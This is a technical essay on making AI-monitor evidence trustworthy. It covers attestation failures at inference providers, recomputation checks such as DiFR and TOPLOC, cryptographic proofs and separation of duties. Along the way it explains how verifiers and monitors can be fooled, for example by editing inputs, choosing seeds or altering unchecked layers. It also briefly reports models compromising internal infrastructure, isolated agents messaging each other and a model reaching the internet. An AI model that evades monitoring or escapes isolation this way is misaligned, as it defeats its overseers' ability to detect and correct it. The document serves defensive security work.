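Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake login credentials and unique web links. If someone used one, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), this exposed break-ins that three companies running models for others had not known about. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such companies, announced on November 22 that it had removed three of them. It had not named them by December 1, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), but Miller reports that Phala was apparently one.

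Phala runs models only in TEEs, and Miller argues that a TEE used properly should have stopped the theft. But the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. The attack also depended on a breach of Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the TEE didn't protect. It isn't clear exactly when the attacker got in, but the earliest of the three break-ins Dragos found began in mid-July. OpenRouter sent Phala no traffic after November 11, and Phala published a detailed incident report in November.

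A valid attestation report can show what a protected server is running, but it provides no evidence about a server that handles prompts with the protection bypassed. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which traffic from Phala's customers passed through software left in a bypass mode.

Attestation had revealed a related weakness months earlier. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that Miller runs, checks providers' attestation daily. On May 5 it recorded that Phala models sold through a service called RedPill were starting from a developer version of the operating system, which let the operator install a key for logging in as administrator. The measurement covered the start-up script that installed the key, so anyone who read the script could see the risk. But customers' software couldn't remove the risk, and Phala had not switched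 to the production version. It is unclear whether this weakness played any part in the later break-in.

Phala had suffered a separate attack at the start of June. A bug in its ordinary cloud interface let someone change other customers' confidential virtual machines, and Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) warns that a malicious start-up script may have read secrets stored in the machines' settings. The fix came about 17 hours after the first confirmed intrusion. Machines that used Phala's blockchain-based key management weren't affected. Phala told affected customers to replace their machines and secrets. Its *Post-Mortem* (2026) adds that the company reversed every unauthorised change and banned the accounts involved.

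### NEAR AI's flaw inside the enclave

At NEAR AI, an attacker ran code inside the TEE. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on November 9, traces the intrusion to a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program that runs language models. On November 8, the attacker could have observed requests on one server as the model processed them, including requests in confidential mode. Miller dates the intrusion to November 6–8.

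Attestation could identify the software on that server, but the software was unsafe. SGLang has control functions that are meant to require an administrator's password, and Miller found that NEAR AI had never set one in its published configuration. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests reach those functions. As NEAR AI acknowledges, confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host machine but not from a vulnerability in the program handling the data.

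The attacker then moved into systems outside the TEE and downloaded account details for about 100 users, along with chat history, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older deployment. NEAR AI revoked all active sessions and administrator credentials, fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to the SGLang project. It now says it will examine its model-serving software as rigorously as the enclave. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that the company had not said whether it had contacted everyone whose requests passed through the affected server.

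If the coding agent's recorder shares a confidential virtual machine with the program that runs the model, an attacker who breaks into that program might be able to change the transcript before the recorder signs it, without changing the measurement. NEAR AI's report describes stolen and exposed data but no altered answers.

A smaller trusted computing base would reduce this risk, but language models need a lot of supporting software. The recorder could run in a separate TEE, which would make it harder to attack through the model server, although it would still rely on that server for the model's reasoning.

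### Venice's unprotected key

Venice resells models that run on other companies' machines, and Phala provides confidential computing for Venice's encrypted mode. As in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the customer's software encrypts the prompt with a public key from the attestation report. The request also includes a second key, which the enclave uses to encrypt the answer.

In November a researcher known as KTibow reported that this second key is sent outside the encrypted part of the request. Miller explains that Venice's server rewrites the field containing the key in every request. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could therefore substitute their own key and read the answer. In a November 25 post, KTibow said the flaw could expose the whole conversation. NEAR AI designed the message format, and Phala still supports it as an older option.

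Attestation showed that the key for the prompt came from an enclave, but not that the key for the answer came from the customer. The second key therefore lacked integrity, in the sense used earlier.

KTibow reported a weakness, not a theft, and Venice doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

### Settings and code the measurement misses

The best-documented examples of unmeasured settings come from WhatsApp's private AI service. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems the firm found before launch, eight of them severe. The service loaded some settings after the hardware had measured the enclave. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the enclave load extra code, and its attestation report would still have passed verification.

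The host machine also supplied unmeasured tables describing the available hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have used false entries to gain access to protected memory. Meta now limits what the settings can contain, and its start-up software checks the tables.

Compromised firmware can also get past the recommended check for old firmware by reporting a false version. WhatsApp's software was exposed to this because it relied on the version stated in the attestation report. Meta switched to the version in AMD's signed certificate, and a monitor should check that version too.

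The reports also lacked a nonce, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have kept replaying its report. Meta added the TLS nonce, but researchers later found this design vulnerable to relay attacks. In all, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated low severity or informational.

In August, Juraj Bednar (2026), who wrote a program for using Venice's encrypted mode, found further gaps in the enclave that Phala ran for Venice. The enclave built its own program at start-up, using stored files that the measurement didn't cover. The measurement therefore identified the source code the enclave was supposed to build, but not the program that ran. Publishing a reproducible build wouldn't fix this unless the enclave also proved that it was running the resulting file.

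The same gaps would matter in different ways for the coding agent:

| Gap | Where reviewers found it | What it could allow in the running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settings loaded after measurement | WhatsApp, since fixed | An administrator makes the approved recorder omit the engineer's note |
| Program built from unmeasured files | Phala's enclave for Venice | An altered recorder runs under an approved measurement |
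| Administrator's login key that attestation doesn't reveal | Phala's enclave for Venice | An administrator edits the transcript before the recorder signs it |
| Unmeasured software on the machine that runs the model | Venice's route | The recorder accurately records output that someone has already changed |

Bednar found no evidence that anyone had exploited the gaps on Venice's route. His fuller article, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, still concludes that the service provides much more evidence than an ordinary company's promise not to keep prompts.

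### Refusing service when a check fails

An attestation check doesn't protect users if the service ignores a failure. Phala's enclave for Venice checked the attestation of the next machine before forwarding a prompt. Bednar found that if the check failed, the enclave recorded the failure in a signed receipt and sent the prompt anyway. The software had an option to refuse instead, but it was off, and Venice's interface returned an error to customers who tried to turn it on.

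An auditor can use the receipt, but the prompt has already been sent. The command runner would be doing the same thing if it deleted "archive" and noted that it couldn't verify the monitor's "allow".

A check can also accept machines or statements that it should reject. In May, *Is private inference real yet?* reported that NEAR AI's gateway had no list of approved software, so it accepted any machine with up-to-date Intel TDX protection. It also found that a Phala verification program read signed statements from Intel and NVIDIA without checking the signatures. Earlier in the year, Phala (2026) had fixed a library that accepted attestation reports without proof that the right Intel component had signed them.

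The dashboard's best example of a strict customer program is Hermes, an AI agent that can use NEAR AI's models. Hermes accepts only specific versions of the software, so when NEAR AI changes a version, a person must review and approve the change before Hermes will accept it. Hermes also checks that the model it receives is the one it requested. On May 5, this check detected a service supplying a Qwen model instead of the requested DeepSeek model.

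Strict checks will sometimes stop useful work. If the software company updates its recorder without updating the monitor's list, the monitor will reject genuine transcripts and the coding agent will have to wait. That probably gives companies a reason to turn enforcement off during an outage and leave it off. A deletion can usually wait for a person to investigate, but an agent that keeps a live service running may not be able to stop safely.

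### How well outside review worked

Volunteers came close to preventing the NEAR AI break-in. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has published reviews of every NEAR AI software image since July, dozens in all. In August, teemoon recorded that SGLang's control functions needed no password, and in September that NEAR AI's proxy was their only protection against outside requests.

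Miller quotes teemoon's admission that its reviews recorded "the open door" but missed the two weaknesses the attacker used, a control function that could run code and a flaw in the proxy.

Four volunteer reviews from March onwards missed the Venice flaw, although all four examined the relevant code. Miller wrote one and Bednar wrote two. Bednar used AI models in his August work, including one to check the results, and concluded that Venice "genuinely cannot read your prompts". KTibow's report in November contradicted that. Outside review eventually found the flaw, but only after customers had relied on the encryption for months.

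Scores can also be misleading. In May, Miller's dashboard rated NEAR AI above Phala, partly because NEAR AI publicly recorded changes to its software. That rating reflected how easily outsiders could detect a change, but a program with a complete public record of changes can still contain a serious bug.

Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software, in which two consultants from zkSecurity examined parts of dstack from May 26 to June 13, 2025. Phala promptly addressed the findings, but a single audit soon becomes outdated when a service changes its software as often as NEAR AI does. Miller also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty programme that pays outsiders to report flaws in this software.

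Trail of Bits advises companies to bring in security reviewers early and to test what happens when parts of the system misbehave or receive malicious data. The firm sells such reviews, but its results at WhatsApp support the advice, even though it missed the relay attack.

### Lessons for a monitor

Dragos caught the thieves because they used the fake credentials they had stolen. Someone who removes the engineer's note from a transcript doesn't have to use anything afterwards, so the same method wouldn't expose them. The monitor's operator would need a second record to compare with the transcript.

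A customer of a privacy service can't take back a prompt sent to an unsafe machine. A monitor has an advantage here, because it can still answer "hold" after receiving a transcript from a machine that fails attestation, and "archive" will survive if the command runner waits for a valid "allow".

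## Checking outputs and activations by recomputing them

Signatures depend on the keys of the machine that sends the transcript, and attestation depends on its enclave. A company can instead have a second machine, under someone else's control, repeat some of the model's computation and compare the results. Researchers call this inference verification. If an insider rewrote the coding agent's reasoning about "archive" after the model produced it, the second machine's result should not match the record. To hide the change, the insider would have to tamper with both machines.

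### Why honest runs give different answers

A language model often gives different answers to the same question even when it always picks the most likely next token, which should in principle make its answers identical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical runs of Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers.

Recomputing an output can give a different result because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers at every step, and how it splits up each sum depends on how many requests it is processing together. According to the Thinking Machines post quoted by Willison (2025), this varying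 load is the main reason nearly all language model services give inconsistent answers. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, can vary even more, because the route may depend on other customers' requests.

Most of these differences are harmless. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change everything it writes afterwards. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's API with fixed random seeds over thousands of completions and found few differences, concentrated at a small number of positions.

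#### Batch-invariant computation

Thinking Machines published replacement routines that add numbers in the same order however busy the server is, and got identical results each time it ran Qwen3-8B with them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes applying the same approach to SGLang, the program involved in the NEAR AI break-in. With these routines, a verifier can rerun the model and require an exact match.

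However, both machines need the same model, software and type of GPU. Many companies use a mix of GPUs, and a verifier built from different software is less likely to share a flaw with the server it checks. A verifier that uses a different GPU or different software has to tolerate small differences in the recomputed values without accepting forgeries.

### Scoring each token

Karvonen and colleagues measure how far each recorded token is from the one the verifier would have chosen. The verifier runs the model once over the whole recorded input and output, which produces the model's predictions at every position. This is typically three to five times faster than generating a new answer, which might also diverge from the recorded one after a few words.

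The verifier also has to reproduce the randomness. At each position, the model assigns a number ℓᵢ, called a logit, to every possible token *i*. Many servers then add random noise and choose the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = ℓᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's answers are, and *g*ᵢ is noise that the server generates from a starting number called the seed. A verifier that knows the seed can generate the same noise. If the record contains token *t*\* and the verifier would have chosen *t̂*, the score, called Token-DiFR, is

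δ = *z*(*t̂*) − *z*(*t*\*)

Suppose the recorded output describes the "archive" as "empty", but the verifier would have chosen "vital". If the totals are 7.1 for "empty" and 7.2 for "vital", rounding could explain the difference. If they are 2.0 and 7.2, it almost certainly can't. The verifier caps very large scores, averages all the scores over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold set from honest runs. In those runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly and scored zero.

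#### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each configuration. They ran the models correctly on two types of GPU, then introduced faults such as quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest model to check. The figures measure how well the scores separate faulty runs from honest ones, using only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

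| Fault | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong random seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model weights reduced to 4 bits | 0.792 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored attention data reduced to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.718 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The paper's main result is a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, with no limit on the rate of false alarms. With the 1% limit, the score falls to 0.977. The method missed the temperature change because switching between the two types of GPU altered honest results more than the temperature change did. With matching GPUs and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

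#### Finding one altered sentence

These faults affected whole runs, but a forger might change only one sentence, which averaging over thousands of tokens could easily hide. In a test closer to that case, Karvonen and colleagues made the server pick randomly between the model's top two tokens 1% of the time. The average failed to detect this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a version that counted only the most extreme scores perfectly separated altered runs from unaltered ones with 10,000 tokens.

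A single strange token is weak evidence. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of correctly generated tokens received the most suspicious score possible on a similar measure, or about two in a correctly generated transcript of 2,000 tokens. Several such tokens in the sentence about "archive" would be much stronger evidence, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test edited sentences.

Even a consistently high score can have an innocent explanation. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two produced scores consistent with their advertised settings, and the other three diverged more. Two of those three used an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

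### Checking activations

When the verifier picks the same token as the record, Token-DiFR gives no further information about the computation behind it. Activations are more informative because they change slightly even when the chosen token doesn't. But a modern model produces at least 4,096 activation values per token at a single layer, so sending them all takes a lot of bandwidth.

Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compresses them into a fingerprint:

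*f* = *Pa*

Here *a* is the list of activations for one token, and *P* is a random matrix that turns it into a much shorter list, often of 2 to 32 numbers. Both machines generate *P* from a shared seed. The verifier recomputes the activations, makes its own fingerprint *f̂* and measures the distance between the two:

*d* = ‖*f* − *f̂*‖

A random projection can serve as a fingerprint of activations because it roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart too. Unlike an ordinary hash, the fingerprint changes only slightly when rounding changes the activations slightly.

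Activation-DiFR also needs far less text than Token-DiFR. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, it scored 0.985 for 4-bit weights after two tokens. For the 8-bit attention data, it reached 0.998 after 16 tokens, whereas Token-DiFR needed thousands.

This could solve the binding problem described earlier for monitors that read activations. If an attacker swaps in activations from another request, a verifier that runs the model on the real transcript will get different ones, and the fingerprints won't match. The fingerprint would have to cover the same layers the monitor reads. A monitor's operator who has a copy of the model could also compute the activations directly and ignore the server's version, which would take one pass through the model for each transcript.

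Matching activations don't prove that the model wrote the text. A forger can write a false transcript, run the real model over it and record the activation fingerprints, which will match perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues say a match proves "reconstructability" rather than authentic generation. In their test with the wrong seed, activation fingerprints scored only 0.506, barely better than guessing. They recommend checking both outputs and activations when confidence matters most.

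#### TOPLOC

An earlier method, *TOPLOC* (2025), records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer and encodes them as a polynomial. The encoding takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space needed for the full activations. In the paper's own tests, *TOPLOC* detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

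Later tests were less favourable to TOPLOC. Karvonen and colleagues report that its single threshold for all models misses small deviations such as quantization. When they fitted thresholds to each case, TOPLOC worked well but needed more data than Activation-DiFR. In the hardest comparison, with different GPUs at each end, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to match the accuracy Activation-DiFR reached with 7.25.

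*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using TOPLOC while training a reasoning model on computers that the organisers didn't control. Validators could check the results up to 100 times faster than those computers produced them. They could also save time by checking only a random sample, because contributors didn't know which results would be checked and lost their reward if caught cheating.

### A separate verification server

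All these checks need a trustworthy machine to run them. Rinberg and colleagues propose a verification server that works as follows:

1. The gateway between users and the model server logs every input, output and random seed, along with the model and software versions.
2. The verification server picks records at random and recomputes them with trusted copies of the model and software.
3. The security team investigates if the differences exceed a set limit.

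Karvonen and colleagues designed their check to catch attackers who control the model server and use the model's answers to smuggle out its weights, but it can also detect other tampering and ordinary bugs. They cite a bug that kept Anthropic's models from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks.

The verification server doesn't have to answer users quickly, so it can run simple code that people can review closely. It could also run in a trusted execution environment or stay almost entirely disconnected from other systems. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that several independent teams could each run their own server. After a break-in, the company could use a version of the code from before the attacker arrived.

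This design depends on the log being complete and accurate, and on attackers being unable to predict or influence which records the verification server checks. The model server also must not choose its own seeds. Otherwise, someone could run the request about "archive" repeatedly and record only the answer they wanted, and that answer would pass. The verification server holds another copy of the weights that could be stolen, so Rinberg and colleagues recommend strictly limiting the data it can send out.

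#### Error rates

The experiments tested four models on 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. A token with a poor score counts as "suspicious" if it is among the model's top choices and "dangerous" if it isn't. Adding this ranking reduced false alarms at any level of protection.

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻² (1%) for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). The method suggests that the rate applies to individual tokens. If so, a 1,000-token transcript would contain about ten false alarms at the higher rate, while only about one such transcript in ten would contain any at the lower rate.

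The company also has to decide how to combine the scores. Rinberg and colleagues found no rule that suits every case, because an attacker might concentrate changes in one user's session or spread them across many. For the coding agent, combining scores by sentence and by session would probably be more useful than one average for the whole server.

### Proofs that avoid rerunning the model

Cryptography can reduce the verifier's work, or let a company prove something about its model without giving anyone the weights.

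#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The verifier needs neither the weights nor a GPU. In theory this is the strongest option for a customer of a company that keeps its models secret.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to create a proof. The zkLLM system needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, and ZKTorch needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. These systems also restrict models to integer arithmetic, which is inefficient on GPUs, according to *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

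Sources disagree about what zkLLM's proving time of 803 seconds covers. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days to prove 2,000 tokens, which assumes 803 seconds per token. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) treats 803 seconds as the time for a complete inference. One pass can cover every position in a finished transcript, so 18 days is probably too pessimistic for checking a stored record. But even 803 seconds, more than 13 minutes, is far too long to wait for a verdict on each command.

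#### TensorCommitments

TensorCommitments, published in February 2026, proves much less but requires much less computation. A commitment is a short value that fixes a set of data without revealing it. The server commits to the model's activations before learning which layers the verifier will check. It then supplies the requested values with proofs that they match the commitment, and the verifier recalculates those values from the model's weights. The verifier needs a copy of the weights, but not a GPU or a full run of the model.

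On LLaMA2-13B, the server took an extra 98.6 milliseconds on a 10.2-second inference, or 0.97%. The check took about 12 milliseconds. Baser and colleagues report that it detected 96% of attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. They designed some of the attacks to leave the final layer almost unchanged, and TOPLOC checks only that layer. On three newer models, detection ranged from 95% to 96%, with overhead below 1%.

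The guarantee is still a matter of probability. Suppose a layer contains false values. Leaving aside the negligible chance of breaking the cryptography, the chance that the verifier accepts them is at most

1 − *p*[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

where *p* is the chance of checking that layer, ρ is the share of its values that are wrong by more than the allowed tolerance, and *k* is the number of values checked. If the verifier picks the layer half the time, 1% of its values are wrong and the verifier checks 300 of them, the limit is about 52%.

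If the verifier always checks the layers that most affect the output, a dishonest server that knows this can tamper with the others and never get caught. In Baser and colleagues' tests, checking randomly chosen layers instead reduced the share of undetected attacks from 100% to about 20%, but it missed 10.6% of the attacks that changed the answer, up from 4.0%.

The method also depends on a one-time setup, and anyone who compromised that setup could break the commitments. Baser and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't prove the whole computation was correct or show where a transcript came from.

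#### IMMACULATE

IMMACULATE, also from February 2026, lets a provider keep its weights secret. The provider publishes a hash commitment to its model. An auditor sends questions while posing as an ordinary customer, and the provider commits to the logits behind each answer. The auditor then asks the provider to prove how far those logits were from the results of a full-precision run.

The routine recording reduced throughput by 1% or less. In the prototype, producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as answering the question. The prototype's proofs came from an Intel TDX enclave, so they depend on the kind of attestation that DDRop broke, although Guo and colleagues present their approach as avoiding special GPU hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the enclave but would require much more computation.

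Each audit catches only some dishonest answers. The detection rate was 42% to 99% when the provider substituted a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% when it reduced the model's precision. Guo and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate at less than 1 in 100,000, but their tests were too small to measure such a low rate directly.

They make up for weak individual checks with many queries. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each audit catches 1% of the altered ones, a 95% chance of at least one detection requires

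*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000

queries. Their proposed rule also ignores up to three alarms a day to avoid accusing an honest provider. With that allowance, the chance of catching this provider on any given day falls to about 35%, but over a month detection is almost certain.

#### Costs and access to the weights

| Method | Who needs the weights | Extra cost to the model's operator | What the verifier does |
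| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-DiFR | Operator and verifier | Almost none, but it must share seeds | One pass through the model |
| Activation-DiFR | Operator and verifier | Computing and sending fingerprints | One pass through the model |
| TOPLOC | Operator and verifier | About 8 bytes per token | One pass through the model |
| TensorCommitments | Operator and verifier | 0.97% more time on LLaMA2-13B | Checks selected values in about 12 milliseconds |
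| IMMACULATE | Operator only | Up to 1% less throughput, plus slow proofs for audited requests | Checks the proof |
| zkLLM | Operator only | 803 seconds of proving on LLaMA-2-13B | Checks the proof in about 4 seconds |

If the software company's coding agent uses a model with public weights, the company can choose any of these methods. If the agent uses a secret model through an API, the company depends on the provider's cooperation. The provider could supply proofs, offer attested inference or let a trusted outside auditor run a verification server.

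### How many records to check

Recomputing every transcript would be expensive, so verifiers usually check a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is approximately

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If someone has altered 1% of the records, checking 300 at random gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered record. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that checking 460 would raise this to 99%. A verifier that needs 100 altered records to confirm a pattern would have to check about 12,460 records.

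These numbers depend on the share of altered records and hardly at all on the size of the log. This makes sampling very efficient against widespread tampering, but almost useless against a single forgery. The table assumes 300 checks in a log of 100,000 transcripts:

| Altered transcripts | Chance of finding at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |
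| 1 | 0.3% |

To have a 95% chance of finding the one altered transcript, the verifier would have to check 95,000.

All these figures assume that the verifier detects every false record it checks. If it detects only half, the chance of catching someone who altered 1% of the log falls from 95% to 78%. A false-alarm rate of 1% per transcript would also produce about three false alarms in 300 checks, roughly as many as the forgeries in the sample.

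Most of this research concerns providers who want to save money. A provider that secretly uses a cheaper model has to do so often to benefit, so checking a small sample will eventually expose it. IMMACULATE relies on this and explicitly excludes attacks that make the provider's computing more expensive. But an insider who wants to hide why the agent deleted "archive" has to alter only one transcript, and may accept a 0.3% chance of discovery.

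The company could improve the odds by checking every transcript that led to a deletion and sampling the rest. Deletions are probably a small share of the agent's work, and the command runner's own list would identify them even if someone had changed the transcripts.

### What a matching result leaves open

Recomputation tests whether the recorded output follows from the recorded input. It can't tell whether that input was the real one.

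The insider could remove the engineer's note from the conversation, run the model again and store the new transcript. The model produced this output from the edited input, so the tokens, activations and proofs are all correct. The verifier would accept the record even though the agent had read the note before it asked to delete "archive". Detecting the substitution requires a signed record of the original input from a machine the insider didn't control.

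Tool results have the same problem. If a command's output in the transcript is false, the verifier feeds the false output to the model and reproduces the agent's response to it. The verifier also cannot recompute a session that was never logged.

The verifier must also have the right model. If someone retrained the coding agent's model to ignore warnings, and the company then copied that model to the verification server, every recomputed token would still match. Comparing the model's hash with the one recorded during safety testing, as in Attestable Audits, would reveal any change made after the tests.

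## How well these mechanisms suit the monitoring of AI systems

Engineers developed most of these mechanisms for organisations that don't trust one another. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a typical arrangement between the owner of the model, the customer who supplies the data, and the provider that runs the machines. Each treats the other two as possible attackers. A hospital that sends patient records to a model in someone else's data centre has a clear reason to check the attestation report, and can do so with its own software.

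AI monitoring often involves just one organisation. When an AI company's engineers use its own coding agent, the company owns the model, supplies the data, runs the monitor, keeps the log and may also own the machines. Signatures and attestation still work, but the same few administrators may be able to produce the proof, approve the software behind it and decide whether to accept it.

### Keys, software approval and report checking

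A signed "allow" is convincing only if the people who run the model server and the command runner can't produce one. That condition fails if one group of administrators manages everyone's keys or the rules for using them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise companies to log each use of the keys that unlock a model, and suggest that the key management system for especially risky models could stay offline until someone needs it. A monitor signs verdicts all day, so its signing key has to stay available, but the key that certifies new signing keys could stay offline.

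Software approval also changes when one company writes the recorder, builds it and chooses the approved measurement. In the three-party arrangement, everyone needs to be able to read the enclave's source code, and if one party controls the build, the others lose their assurance. With one company in charge of all three steps, a valid report shows only that the machine loaded what the company approved. That version could leave out the engineer's note, by mistake or on purpose, and the report would still be valid.

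Someone also has to reject machines that fail the check. A customer has a reason to be strict, because ignoring a failed check risks their own privacy. Inside one company, the team that checks reports may have less reason to be strict, because it may answer to the same manager who wants the coding agent back online.

### Dividing the work between teams

The usual remedy is *separation of duties*, dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. Banks, for example, often require one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it. For the coding agent, one team could run the model server, another could run the monitor and hold its signing key, and a third could review new versions of the recorder and maintain the list of approved measurements. An administrator of the model server who wanted to run an altered recorder would then need help from another team.

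The monitor and the model server have to be as separate as the teams that run them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models compromised parts of its internal research infrastructure in July. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged messages through an internal service for software packages. If the monitor and the model server share an administrator account or a build system, a model that compromises that account or build system could reach both, even if separate teams run them.

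Separate teams also answer to the same management, which could order them all to cooperate. Guarding against that requires a witness outside the company, who wouldn't need to see any transcripts. If the witness received the log's latest hash every minute, a year of hashes would take up about 17 megabytes. METR's investigators studied transcripts of OpenAI's agents after the incident in July. In a case like that, independently held hashes would let investigators confirm that nobody had altered or removed records since the company logged them.

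An outsider needs enough access to make the check meaningful. When AVERI tested a Gemini model, for instance, it still had to trust Google's own data centre and attestation service. In its policy paper, OpenAI calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. Such an institution could also keep log hashes and its own list of approved software, probably at a small fraction of the cost of testing models.

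### Transcripts, activations and verdicts compared

The table shows the published mechanism that comes closest to protecting each kind of message:

| Message | Published mechanism | Property it supplies | Measured cost | What it leaves unproved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts | AEX signatures, plus a hash-chained log with an outside witness | Origin, integrity and binding of each answer to its request, freshness if the request includes a nonce, and detection of records removed after the witness's last check | 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify a response | That the server recorded everything, and that what the model wrote is true |
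| Activations | Activation-DiFR fingerprints | Binding of the activations to the recorded text and the stated model | One pass through the model for each check, and often 2 to 32 numbers per token to send | That the model wrote the text, and that the recorded input was the real one |
| Verdicts | KNOX signatures made inside a TEE | Origin, integrity, and binding to the action and the rules applied | 0.1 milliseconds per signature, and less than 1% of running time in total | That the verdict was correct, and that a tool did only what the monitor allowed |

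Verdicts are the easiest to protect because they are short, they come from one program, and the command runner can refuse to act without one. Transcripts are harder because several machines contribute to them, and the model server is the only source of the model's reasoning.

The evidence is most limited for activations, although companies already monitor them. The review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes *probes*, small classifiers that detect warning signs in a model's activations and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Anthropic's version reads every layer, while Google DeepMind's reads one layer in the middle. If each layer needed its own fingerprint of 32 numbers, an 80-layer model would have to send 2,560 numbers per token for Anthropic's version and 32 for Google DeepMind's. Karvonen and colleagues tested their fingerprints on faults such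 as reduced precision, not on the inputs to a safety monitor, so it is unclear how small a change to a probe's input the fingerprints would detect.

### When the verdict must come first

Proof adds a millisecond or two to a live verdict, far less than the time a language model takes to produce one. The slower steps, such as attesting the machine, can happen once, when the connection opens.

People take much longer. On September 20, 2026, a research model at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. At the average rate of the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent would take more than 350 actions in that time.

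OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The delay exists because the system caches its permission checks, reusing a recent approval for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI accepted this delay so that the system doesn't have to check before every step, but is working to reduce it to zero. A command runner could use a cached approval for harmless commands, such as listing a folder, and require a fresh one before deleting "archive".

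If the same system becomes unavailable, frontier research models stop producing output. Stopping output is also the safer choice when a monitor fails, but it makes the monitor's reliability much more important, since every outage stops the agents' work.

Many monitors also work in stages, so one request can produce several verdicts. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, an automated investigation and finally people. Each later stage relies on messages from the one before. If the company signed only the final verdict, an auditor could not tell from it why an earlier stage had dismissed a case, so the company would need to sign and log the earlier decisions too.

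### Frequent changes to models and software

A measurement identifies one exact version of a program, which suits software that rarely changes, such as the loader from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. A small recorder could probably stay the same for months too. The monitor is likely to change more often as its developers correct its mistakes, and someone independent has to approve each new version. If approval takes a week, a company will be tempted to skip it when a monitor needs an urgent fix.

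These mechanisms suit training much less well than deployment. OpenAI monitors its frontier models during research as well as after release, and training keeps changing a model's weights. A minute spent hashing the weights at startup, as in Duddu and He's system, hardly matters for a model that serves customers for weeks, but it would be a serious burden if training replaced the weights every few minutes. A verification server would also need a copy of each version whose outputs it checked.

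Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design does not cover training or interpretability research, which studies what a network computes internally, often by reading activations. Because a TEE disables debugging tools, any program that reads activations has to be part of the approved software.

### Large deployments

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the connections between accelerators out of scope. A company that spreads one model over more GPUs than their confidential mode supports (eight on NVIDIA's current systems) can't attest the whole computation. It could still attest the recorder and the monitor, which need far less hardware, but the recorder would have to accept the model's output without verifying it.

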